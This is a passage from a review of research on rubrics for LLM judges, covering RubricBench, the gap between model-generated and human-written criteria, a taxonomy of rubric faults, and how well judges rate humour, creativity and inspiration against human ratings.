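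Zhang and colleagues count two criteria as a match only if both would accept and reject practically the same responses. Under this strict rule, a general check for quality doesn't match a check for Markdown structure. Their matching model agreed with human annotators on 79% of 200 sampled criteria. Because recall depends on the matching rule, recall figures from studies with different rules are not comparable.

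### RubricBench

To build RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues selected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing collections, choosing those likely to mislead a judge. A pair had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- the prompt made several demands, some of them implicit, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents;
- the worse response looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident;
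- the written reasoning of model judges about the pair contained at least two errors.

Chat makes up 37% of the pairs, coding and science 24% each, instruction following 9% and safety 7%.

Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria, including implicit ones. For example, if a prompt asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors, a good response should include rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt mentions neither.

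Each judge compared the responses without a rubric, using a rubric it had written from the prompt, and using the human-written rubric. The table shows how often each judge picked the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric | Gap between the two rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
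| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

All seven judges did better with their own rubric than with none, but for six of them the improvement was less than seven points. Some of this improvement may come from closer reading, since a judge with a rubric has to assess both responses on every criterion before choosing. The human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points.

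Newer models haven't closed the gap. It was 28 points in Pan and colleagues' later test with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 19 points with the newest generator Deng and colleagues tried.

More computation didn't help either. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the model revise its rubric over several rounds changed accuracy by about a point at most. By contrast, with only two criteria chosen at random from each human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, 17 points more than with a complete rubric of its own.

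#### People can't rescue a poor rubric

A judge might do badly with generated criteria because it misapplies them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric.

| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People did 31 points worse with the generated rubric than with the human-written one, and Gemini did 29 points worse. With the same rubric, Gemini did only 7 to 9 points worse than people. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to indicate that most of the loss came from the criteria.

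### Missing and misplaced criteria

Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria themselves with criteria written by people. They tested RocketEval, a checklist method, and four methods discussed earlier, including Cook and colleagues' checklist method (TICK) and Xie and colleagues' method (Auto-Rubric).

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Rubric recall | Unmatched rate |
|---|---|---|---|
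| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval, the best method, missed almost half of the human criteria, even though it starts from general criteria that people wrote. Longer rubrics recovered more, but inefficiently. OpenRubrics generated 3.5 times as many criteria as RocketEval, and its recall was 12 points higher.

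Higher recall barely improved accuracy. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, RocketEval, Auto-Rubric and OpenRubrics all scored between 56.6% and 58.1%. These scores are surprisingly low, because a recall of 47.5% amounts to about two criteria from a typical human rubric, and two random human criteria were enough for 75.4%. One explanation is that the other dozen or so generated criteria outweigh the useful ones. Another is that models mostly recover explicit requirements, which both responses may already meet, and miss the implicit ones that distinguish them. Both explanations could be true. A developer can fix the first problem by deleting criteria or changing their weights, but the second requires someone to supply the missing requirement.

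Generated criteria also tend to be rigid about unnecessary things more often than human criteria do. A model rated 574 human criteria and 732 generated ones from 1 to 5 for how necessary each was to the user's request and for how rigid it was. It considered 13.7% of the generated criteria both rigid and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. More rigid criteria also tended to be rated more necessary, but the correlation was weaker for generated criteria (0.13) than for human ones (0.31).

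#### Savings over 30 years

In one RubricBench prompt, a user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The answer depends on the interest rate, which the user doesn't give. At 3% a year, a single deposit of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000, and at 5% it would grow to about 519,000. If the user means to deposit 120,000 every year, the total at 3% would be about 5.7 million.

The human rubric checks whether the response points out that the rate and compounding frequency are missing, avoids calculating from guesses, and asks the user for the missing information. The generated rubric instead checks whether the arithmetic is right given the response's assumptions.

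One response asks the user for the rate, so it meets the human-written criteria but fails the generated rubric, which requires a number. The other response assumes a rate of 3% and calculates a total, so it scores higher on the generated rubric. The arithmetic criterion would be reasonable if the user had stated the rate, but here it gives credit to a response that made one up.

The human-written rubric is debatable too. The most useful response might ask for the rate and also give a clearly labelled example at 3%, but it would fail the second criterion.

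#### From SQL to Mongo

Another user asks for a Java program that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and says it must handle all cases. No program of reasonable length can do this. The human-written rubric requires the response to say so, state which queries the program supports and which it doesn't, and provide code for the supported ones.

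The generated rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular software library and code structure, neither of which the user mentioned. One response passes even though it claims to handle everything and contains only a partial converter. The other explains the limits and provides working code for a subset, but fails because it is incomplete.

In both cases, the model turned the wording of the request into a checklist without assessing whether the request could be met as written. RubricArmor's attacks on a rubric might catch the false claim of completeness if the quality judge recognizes it as a fault.

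### Errors in applying correct criteria

Even with human-written rubrics, the most accurate judge in the main comparison was wrong on about 15% of pairs. Some of these are pairs on which people could reasonably disagree, but Zhang and colleagues also found four kinds of error in how judges used the criteria:

- **Treating a requirement as optional.** A user needed a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge noted that one response supplied only a fragment, then chose it for its better explanation.
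- **Counting criteria of unequal importance.** A story had to feature a real NFL quarterback and take the form of a screenplay. Neither response met the NFL requirement, so the judge chose the one that passed four of the five criteria.
- **Inventing a tie-breaker.** Two responses about drinking water met every criterion. The judge picked one because it fitted healthy habits slightly better, which the rubric didn't mention.
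- **Refusing to reject both.** For another pair of answers to the SQL request, the judge chose code that compiled, although the part that should convert the queries consisted only of comments.

A clearer rubric could prevent some of these errors. Marking certain criteria as mandatory would address the first two, and an explicit rule for ties would address the third. Having a program add up separate yes/no verdicts would also stop a judge from overruling its own findings, but unless the criteria had weights, it would worsen the problem of their unequal importance.

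### Criteria for a whole kind of task

RubricBench tests prompt-specific criteria. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) examines the broader criteria that models write for a whole dataset. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model writes criteria with definitions and scales, and models then use them to score responses. The paper tests five older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B.

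Each model usually wrote five to eight criteria per dataset. Siro and colleagues calculated the share of a model's distinct criteria that matched a criterion in the dataset's human rubric, which is 1 minus the unmatched rate. This share doesn't measure how many human criteria the model missed. The table gives the average for the five models.

| Dataset | Material | Matched, without examples | Matched, with examples |
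|---|---|---|---|
| USR | Dialogue | 91% | 82% |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot responses | 87% | 88% |
| SumPubMed | Biomedical summaries | 73% | 62% |
| SummEval | News summaries | 61% | 49% |

Overlap was high for dialogue and lower for both kinds of summary. Siro and colleagues attribute the low overlap for biomedical summaries, where some models matched only a third of their criteria, to the specialized knowledge involved. But average overlap was even lower for news summaries, so specialized knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The figures are also coarse, because a single match changes a model's result by 20 percentage points when it writes only five criteria.

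Examples in the prompt made the criteria more specific to the task, especially for dialogue and chatbot responses, but they didn't consistently raise the overlap with human criteria. This doesn't necessarily mean the examples failed, because a more specific criterion may be better and still match nothing in a human rubric that contains only broad qualities such as coherence.

#### Consistency between judges and between drafts

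Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own criteria consistently but agree much less with one another. That consistency varied widely, though. They had each model score responses twice, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without. The correlation between the two sets of scores was highest for Mixtral on chatbot responses, at 0.95, but was only 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini on biomedical summaries.

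Agreement with people followed a similar pattern. When models applied the criteria written by people, their scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.8–0.9 for dialogue and chatbot responses, about 0.5 for news summaries and less than 0.3 for biomedical summaries. On technical material, criteria that are fluent and look sensible may not produce useful scores, whether people or models wrote them.

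A single generator can also produce noticeably different rubrics for the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three independently generated rubrics for each of a set of coding tasks. The rubrics were similar in length, averaging 10.4 or 10.5 criteria each time. But on a scale from 0 to 1, scores for the same code had a standard deviation of 0.081 between rubrics, about four times the 0.020 found when a judge scored the code again with the same rubric. The result of comparing a human rubric with only one generated rubric therefore depends partly on chance.

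### Rubrics for reproducing experiments

In some fields, people need days to write a good reference rubric. For example, to grade an AI agent that tries to reproduce a scientific paper's experiments, experts have to work out which steps and results the code must contain. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models could write these rubrics. They compared four ways of prompting the models, using both standard tests.

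Giving the generator additional help brought the scores from its rubrics much closer to those from the human rubrics, and with the best method the agreement was close to the human baseline. The criteria themselves became only modestly more similar to the human ones. A generated rubric can therefore produce roughly the right scores by checking different things, as the toast rubric did for A and B.

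Hong and colleagues also found that the generated criteria were often too fine-grained and tended to give high scores. These faults may be connected. Suppose an expert's only criterion is that the code reproduces the main result, while a model writes four criteria, which are that the code loads the data, sets the learning rate, saves its output and reproduces the main result. Code that fails only to reproduce the result would score 0% on the expert's criterion and 75% on the model's criteria.

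A uniform bias of this kind wouldn't change which agent comes first, but it would matter to anyone who uses a pass mark or wants to know how close agents are to reproducing research unaided. The generated rubrics also adapted less to each paper's field, so the bias may not be uniform.

### Hard pairs and the comparison with no rubric

RubricBench deliberately favours response pairs that mislead judges, so its accuracy figures don't describe ordinary use. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the preferred response only 38.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. A judge with no rubric is much more accurate than that on typical chatbot responses, so a rubric has less room to help. If the judge is already right 80% of the time, even a perfect rubric can add at most 20 percentage points.

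The comparison between generated and human criteria is more robust because both are applied to the same pairs. The gap of 22 to 28 points fairly measures how far generated criteria fall short of human ones on difficult pairs, but probably overstates the shortfall on easy pairs.

A generated rubric is not generally worse than none, though selection also complicates this comparison. All seven judges in the RubricBench comparison did better with their own rubrics, by 1.6 to 19 points. But in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, rubrics written from the task alone made GPT-4o a much less accurate judge.

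Part of the difference may come from the judging format. The main rubric prompt in RubricBench has the judge compare both responses on each criterion and then choose one, so broad criteria can't produce a tie. The selection of pairs probably also contributes, since the benchmark includes pairs chosen because judges without rubrics reasoned badly about them.

RubricBench also has exceptions, where generated criteria lowered accuracy. On safety prompts, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 33.8% of the time with no rubric, 32.5% with TICK's checklists and 31.3% with OpenRubrics' criteria. With only about 80 safety pairs, these drops amount to one or two pairs each. CheckEval's criteria raised accuracy on the same prompts to 38.8%. The largest drop was on science questions, where CheckEval's criteria lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 56.0% to 47.2%.

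The generated rubrics helped little with safety, which matters more than these small losses. No method exceeded 39% with generated rubrics, whereas the human rubrics gave 89–95%. In one example, a user asked for a lurid description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric required a polite refusal, but the generated one checked for dialogue and physical detail, so it rewarded the response that complied. A developer who wants a judge to recognize good refusals shouldn't rely on criteria that a model derives from the request.

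### Unmatched criteria that are still valid

A generated criterion that matches no human-written one may be a mistake, or it may be something the human author didn't think of or bother to write down. RubricBench's data suggest that such omissions are common. Between 54% and 76% of generated criteria had no human match, but a model rating criteria for necessity gave only 17.9% of the generated ones the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements. It gave the same rating to 10.1% of the human ones.

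*DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents write documentation, compared generated rubrics with rubrics that software maintainers wrote without seeing the generated ones. The generated rubrics drew on research into each task and on writing principles that experts had reviewed. They covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, while the maintainers' rubrics covered 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria. Of the 137 criteria that the maintainers' rubrics lacked, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave implicit. When experts later saw the additional criteria, they often agreed with them.

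Recall of 91% is far above anything in RubricBench, so low recall isn't inevitable. The difference may be due to the research behind the generated rubrics, a more lenient definition of a match, or the narrower subject.

Human rubrics also differ from one another. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), several people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's rubrics for the same case differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. One response scored anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on whose rubric was used. Reviewers considered 96% of the generated rubrics either closely aligned with the human ones or different but valid.

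If two experts would match only 60% of each other's criteria, a generated rubric with 50% recall is quite good. A developer who commissions reference rubrics should therefore have two people write some of them independently and measure how well the two rubrics match.

Low recall can also result from flaws in the reference criteria. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research with expert guidance, matched 81% of expert criteria on one benchmark, 61% on another and 41% on a third. On the third, the experts' rubrics list many facts that the question doesn't ask for. A generator that works from the question is unlikely to guess these facts, and a good response might reasonably omit them. The method still matched more expert criteria on all three benchmarks than a direct request for criteria did, which matched between 33% and 46%.

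### Faults in human rubrics

Treating human rubrics as the standard assumes that they are good. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) questioned this assumption for MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by professional philosophers. Models typically meet only 60–75% of these criteria when they analyse a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for the same dilemmas and compared these rubrics with the philosophers'.

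Rubrics from three leading models captured 84–89% of the content of the human-written rubrics, while rubrics from four small models, one with only 3 billion parameters, captured 81–86%. The measure may be too lenient, since it hardly separates a very small model from a leading one. A philosopher's point counts as captured if the underlying idea appears anywhere in the model's rubric, which is much easier to satisfy than RubricBench's rule.

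The generated rubrics also contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human rubrics. The comparison used 100 dilemmas chosen because their human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, so the ratio might be higher for other dilemmas. The ratio is a poor measure of quality, however. Nearly half of the models' additional criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and many of these would apply to almost any dilemma. People more often added consequences specific to the case, such as effects on someone's career or on public institutions.

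#### The generality check

MoReBench's instructions require criteria that most good responses would meet and that don't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human-written criteria against this rule and found that 44% broke it. Zhu and Lazar also had three model judges compare human and generated rubrics on generality, and all three ranked the human ones last.

The wording of the human criteria made them harder to meet. When a human criterion and a generated one made the same or nearly the same point, responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the generated version 89.4%. Philosophers often added a condition, such as requiring the response to be both "suitable and humane" or to explain how a consideration affects the conclusion.

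Models then rewrote the criteria that had failed the check. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100, and every model gained at least 16 points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original rubrics made models look worse at moral reasoning than they are.

This is good evidence that many of the human criteria broke the benchmark's own rule. It is weaker evidence that the rewritten criteria are better, because easier criteria distinguish less between responses. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6 after the rewrite, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, ended up only about one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. The rewrite may have removed some conditions that separated a careful analysis from a list of considerations. Models also did the checking, rewriting and scoring, so a shared preference for their own style could have affected every step.

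#### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Either kind of rubric can be faulty, so a list of faults that applies to both is useful. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy. The examples here are for the wedding toast.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Has a nice tone", with no description of one |
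| No basis for checking | "Gets the family history right", with no facts supplied |
| Several requirements in one | "Is funny, short and easy to follow" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the bride's shyness |
| Irrelevant criterion | "Explains where wedding toasts come from" |
| Too rigid | "Begins with the words 'Dear friends'" |
| Repetition | "Mentions her father" and "Refers to the bride's dad" |
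| Easy to exploit | "Contains at least ten jokes" |
| Wrong weights | 5 points for raising glasses, 1 for mentioning her father |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies a version of RIFT to medical benchmarks and includes another failure, called low signal, in which a rubric gives nearly the same score to responses of clearly different quality. Making MoReBench's criteria more general risks this failure.

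To check the weights of a rubric, Aich and colleagues use a formula from educational testing. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential:

content validity ratio = (essential votes − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

N is the size of the panel. With five members, a criterion that four consider essential has a ratio of (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6, and a criterion that only one considers essential has a ratio of −0.6. A rubric weights its criteria backwards if those with the highest ratios tend to have the lowest weights.

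A panel of five expert roles, all played by a language model, judged that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks had backward weights, which would let a response fail the most important requirements and still score well. This result shows that the model's judgments about what matters differed from the human experts', and people would have to settle which were right.

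Asking a model to find the faults in a rubric is unreliable. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 human-written rubrics in eight of the nine ways, leaving out the weights. When they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric, or to report that there was none, it was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and it never identified a criterion that had no basis for checking. A simple classifier using 17 measurements, such as the number of criteria, their relevance and their repetition, identified the fault in a damaged rubric 75% of the time. However, it relied on the change in each measurement between the original and the damaged version, and a developer with a newly generated rubric has no sound original.

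## Judging humour, inspiration and other matters of taste

A request for a funny speech needs a criterion for humour, even though guides to writing rubrics usually treat subjective wording as a fault. How well a judge can apply such a criterion depends partly on how much people agree about what is funny, because no judge can match all of them when they disagree.

### How far people agree

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 creative professionals agreed when judging model-made web pages, app designs, advertising and brand images, and product videos. The reviewers rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. They consistently agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. For example, one reviewer found an advertising image stylish while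 another found it cheap-looking, and its ratings for visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4.

Agreement also depended on whether the outputs had obvious faults. Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank the same items, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For web pages, W fell from 0.48 for early ideas to 0.33 for nearly finished designs. By then every model's page worked, and reviewers increasingly chose by personal preference. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 to 0.55 as reviewers turned to checkable matters such as typography and contrast. The benchmark had about five reviewers for each kind of work and covers only visual work, so its evidence about writing is indirect.

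In a small test for *HumorGen*, a project that trained a small model to write jokes, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three graduate students to pick the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs. All three made the same choice in 19 pairs (31.7%), compared with about 15 expected by chance. Any two students agreed 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Ajayi and Mitra also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, which they call moderate agreement. However, they counted the model judge as one of the raters, and the students' votes alone imply a value below 0.1. Most pairs compared two good jokes, which makes agreement harder. On the other hand, the researchers had picked these students partly for agreeing with one another on a qualifying task.

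Disagreement like this limits the score that even an ideal judge could get. Suppose a judge predicts perfectly what the whole population thinks on average, but a study compares it with only k people per item. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of r, the judge's correlation with the average of the k ratings will be about

√(kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.68 for two raters and 0.90 for ten. A low correlation can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that the study had too few raters, or both.

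### Humour

In 58.3% of pairs (35 of 60), the judge in HumorGen, Llama 3.3 70B, picked the joke that most of the students preferred. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance. The judge agreed with individual votes 52.4% of the time, almost as often as the students agreed with one another. Three people's votes on similar jokes give a judge very little consensus to match, so the test doesn't show that the judge is worse than a person.

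Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, used jokes that differed much more in quality. The jokes came from Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a sentence or picture. For example, one prompt was about a taxi driver who has "awakened", and a player had him offer to make the traffic jam disappear.

For each of 200 topics, the researchers collected human answers that had received a high, average or low number of votes on a comedy website. They added jokes by three models, a deliberately serious answer, and a popular answer to a different topic. Four Japanese speakers rated every answer from 0 to 4, and the same three models acted as judges. The table shows the average ratings for overall funniness.

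| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, many votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, few votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by models (average of three) | 1.64 | 2.88 | 3.23 | 2.86 |
| Popular answer to another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

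People rated the models' jokes as less funny than average human jokes but funnier than unpopular ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude rated them above the most popular human jokes, while Gemini barely distinguished between the different kinds of jokes. All three judges recognized serious answers as unfunny. They could mostly tell whether an answer was meant to be funny, but not whether people would find it funny.

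Across all the answers, the judges' funniness ratings correlated with people's at 0.17–0.27. Among the most popular human jokes, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.06, so a developer choosing the best of several good jokes would get almost no help from these judges.

#### More specific qualities of a joke

Sakabe and colleagues also had people and judges rate five narrower qualities.

| Quality | What the raters assessed | Correlation between judges and people |
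|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the answer fits the topic | 0.32–0.44 |
| Novelty | Whether others would have thought of it | 0.36–0.39 |
| Clarity | How easy it is to understand | 0.36–0.38 |
| Intelligence | How sophisticated it is | 0.19–0.35 |
| Empathy | How relatable it is | 0.25–0.30 |
| Overall funniness | How funny it is, everything considered | 0.17–0.27 |

Each judge matched people better on all five of these qualities than on funniness. The judges also seemed to combine the qualities differently, as their funniness ratings were most closely related to novelty and people's to empathy. One topic was to tear up a coupon and say a line. The popular human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!", which people found relatable and fairly funny. GPT-4.1's answer, in which someone asked whether the coupon now had zero calories, scored poorly on relatability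 and funniness.

A judge can detect a fault in an answer but barely count it when rating funniness. GPT-4.1 rated the answers borrowed from other topics 1.1 points lower for relevance than the popular answers to the right topic, but only 0.2 points lower for funniness. People rated them 2.1 points lower for relevance and 1.9 points lower for funniness.

All these judges date from 2025, and they rated the six qualities in a single call, which risks a halo effect. Newer judges that rate each quality in a separate call might do better, but someone would need to test them on jokes that are about equally good, where the 2025 judges failed.

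### Creativity and surprise

Separate calls and written definitions did not solve the problem for short stories. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings from 115 people for 200 stories, half written by members of an online forum and half by five recent models. Readers rated eleven qualities from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same qualities on the same scale, with a definition and a separate call for each. Neither the readers nor the model was told who had written a story.

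Readers found the human and model-written stories about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models'. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity and every model-written story a perfect 5, so it couldn't rank the model-written ones.

The judge's scores varied at least a little on the human stories, where their Kendall correlation with readers' judgements was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlation was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration (the amount of detail and development), which is also the easiest quality to see on the page.

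The criterion for surprise was fairly concrete, covering unexpected turns, plot twists and breaks with common expectations. But the judge gave human stories an average of 4.77 for surprise, so it apparently rated nearly all of them as surprising. A model may be able to identify a twist but unable to predict whether readers will expect it.

The judge also seems to apply the word "creative" differently from readers. Readers' ratings for creativity were closely related to their ratings for novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to elaboration and had no clear relation to surprise. Including creativity in a rubric for this judge will therefore tend to reward detail.

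These results come from one older judge, and each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, so the highest possible correlation was low. Most readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in Italian. A model translated the human-written stories, which may have made them sound more like the model-written ones.

Measures that a program calculates from the text were no better. One, the Creativity Index, is based on how much of a story's wording already appears in a large collection of web text. Its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07.

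#### Practical ideas

Models agree with people more when they judge short, practical ideas. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, collected 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Six models and three trained people rated them. The models' average rating had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the people's average, and correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

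The gap between 0.50 and the 0.23 for stories is smaller than it looks, because Kendall correlations are usually lower than Pearson ones. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.23 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35. Trained raters probably also agree more than volunteers do.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining disagreement. They asked the models to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge whether an idea is creative. Only 17 had an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. The models accepted all the standards related to novelty but rejected most of those related to context, such as whether a product is fashionable or comes from a well-known brand. Models that accepted more standards also matched people's ratings better, but six models are too few to show that this was the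 reason.

An experiment with 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter tested whether context affects actual ratings. Some of the 1,195 participants read only a product description, and others also read a sentence about the product's context. That sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. Sentences about brand and fashion had the largest effects on people's ratings.

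The models weren't necessarily wrong. A famous brand doesn't make an idea more original, so a judge that ignores the brand may be fairer than a person, for example when screening research proposals. But a company that wants to know which products its customers will consider creative needs a judge that responds to the same things as its customers do.

### Inspiration and emotional effect

None of these researchers asked people whether a text had inspired them. The closest evidence is the "value" rating from Tutone and colleagues, which covered whether a story was enriching, interesting or emotionally engaging. Readers gave the human-written stories an average of 2.90 and the models' stories 3.08. The judge gave the human-written stories an average of 4.65 and every model-written story a 5. Its ratings of the human-written stories had a weak but statistically significant correlation with readers'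 ratings, lower than the 0.31 correlation for elaboration.

This is weak evidence about inspiration, because a reader can find a story interesting and still be unmoved. Inspiration also concerns what happens after reading. A charity could test a judge of fundraising appeals, for instance, by checking whether the appeals the judge rated as inspiring brought in more volunteers. Without a test like this, a high score for inspiration shows only that the text resembles writing the judge classifies as inspiring.

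### Why agreement between judges misleads

When human ratings are scarce, agreement between two judges can be a poor substitute, because the judges may share preferences that people don't. In HumorGen, two judges from different companies ranked 15 models in almost the same order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.87, but one of them had barely predicted which jokes the students would choose.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of agreement directly. Five LLM judges and three people scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. One of the three rubrics, task quality, covered requirements that a rater could verify. The researchers call the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), subjective.

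They represent each rater's scores as an arrow whose direction depends on which answers the rater scored high or low. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the raters' scores, so identical patterns are 0° apart and unrelated ones are 90° apart. Two judges can score answers similarly to each other but differently from people.

The first three rows of the table show the measured correlations. The last two are estimates for very large panels.

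| Correlation between | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Two people | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A judge and a person | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| A very large panel of judges and a person | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| A very large panel of people and another person | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. Judges and people agreed with each other much less, reaching 58% of the human level on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations, though they reached 88% on task quality. Agreement among judges is therefore not enough to show that they could replace people.

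Averaging several judges helps only with errors that they don't share. If all judges are equally good, the correlation between the average of k judges and one person is

(correlation between a judge and a person) × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between two judges))

For linguistic acceptability, the formula gives 0.21 for one judge, about 0.30 for five, and never more than 0.35. A large panel of people would reach 0.60, because the human view is defined as what people have in common. Mukherjee and colleagues project that no panel of these judges would match even one person on the two subjective rubrics. For hallucinations, a very large panel of judges would reach 0.40, slightly above the 0.36 for one person.

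These results apply to humour only by analogy, because neither rubric concerns taste in the ordinary sense and it is often possible to check whether an answer contains made-up facts. The analogy is still reasonable, since the judges in the Oogiri study all overrated the same irrelevant answers.

#### Giving judges more knowledge

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges often agree because they all reward polish. In one example, a start-up's pitch to investors projected rapid growth from tutoring schoolchildren in China. Three leading models gave it more than 9 out of 10 and missed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

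Song and colleagues then made each judge prepare before scoring by recalling what an expert would know about the task, listing biases it might fall into, and writing its own rubric. With this preparation, two of the judges lowered their scores for the pitch to 6.5 and 3.7, but the third still gave it 9.9.

This preparation raised the correlation between judges by 0.22 for writing about education and by 0.27 for academic writing, but lowered it by 0.06 for literature. Academic writing has conventions that any expert can recall, such as how to cite a source, but no convention settles whether a Gothic horror story should favour an atmosphere of dread or psychological ambiguity.

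The fall for literature is small and comes from fewer than 20 prompts. Song and colleagues also had no human ratings, so they can't say whether the prepared judges were more accurate. Their results do show that a change in agreement is ambiguous, because judges can agree less when some start to notice real faults.

Giving the judges the same general headings also made them agree more. When each judge wrote an entirely separate rubric, the correlations between judges averaged 0.22 for one model's outputs and 0.25 for another's. When all the judges used the headings content, style, structure, language and creativity but still wrote their own criteria, the averages rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Some increase is natural, since judges who measure different things should disagree. But if a developer adds "creativity" to a rubric and the judges' scores converge, that doesn't show whether people would agree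 with the judges.

### What specific checks capture and miss

An obvious remedy is to replace a general quality with specific checks. According to their comments, reviewers in Hopkins and colleagues' study tended to rule out unusable work first, then rank the rest by how well it followed the prompt, and use visual appeal to decide close contests. This suggests that checks suit the first two steps, where people mostly agree.

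The table gives some possible checks. They are only illustrations, and a developer would have to test them against people's choices.

| Quality | What a judge could check | What only the audience can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | The joke fits the request, ends on the twist and doesn't explain itself | Whether they laugh |
| Surprise | The ending changes the meaning of an earlier event | Whether they saw it coming |
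| Inspiration | The speech names something a listener could do this week | Whether they want to do it |

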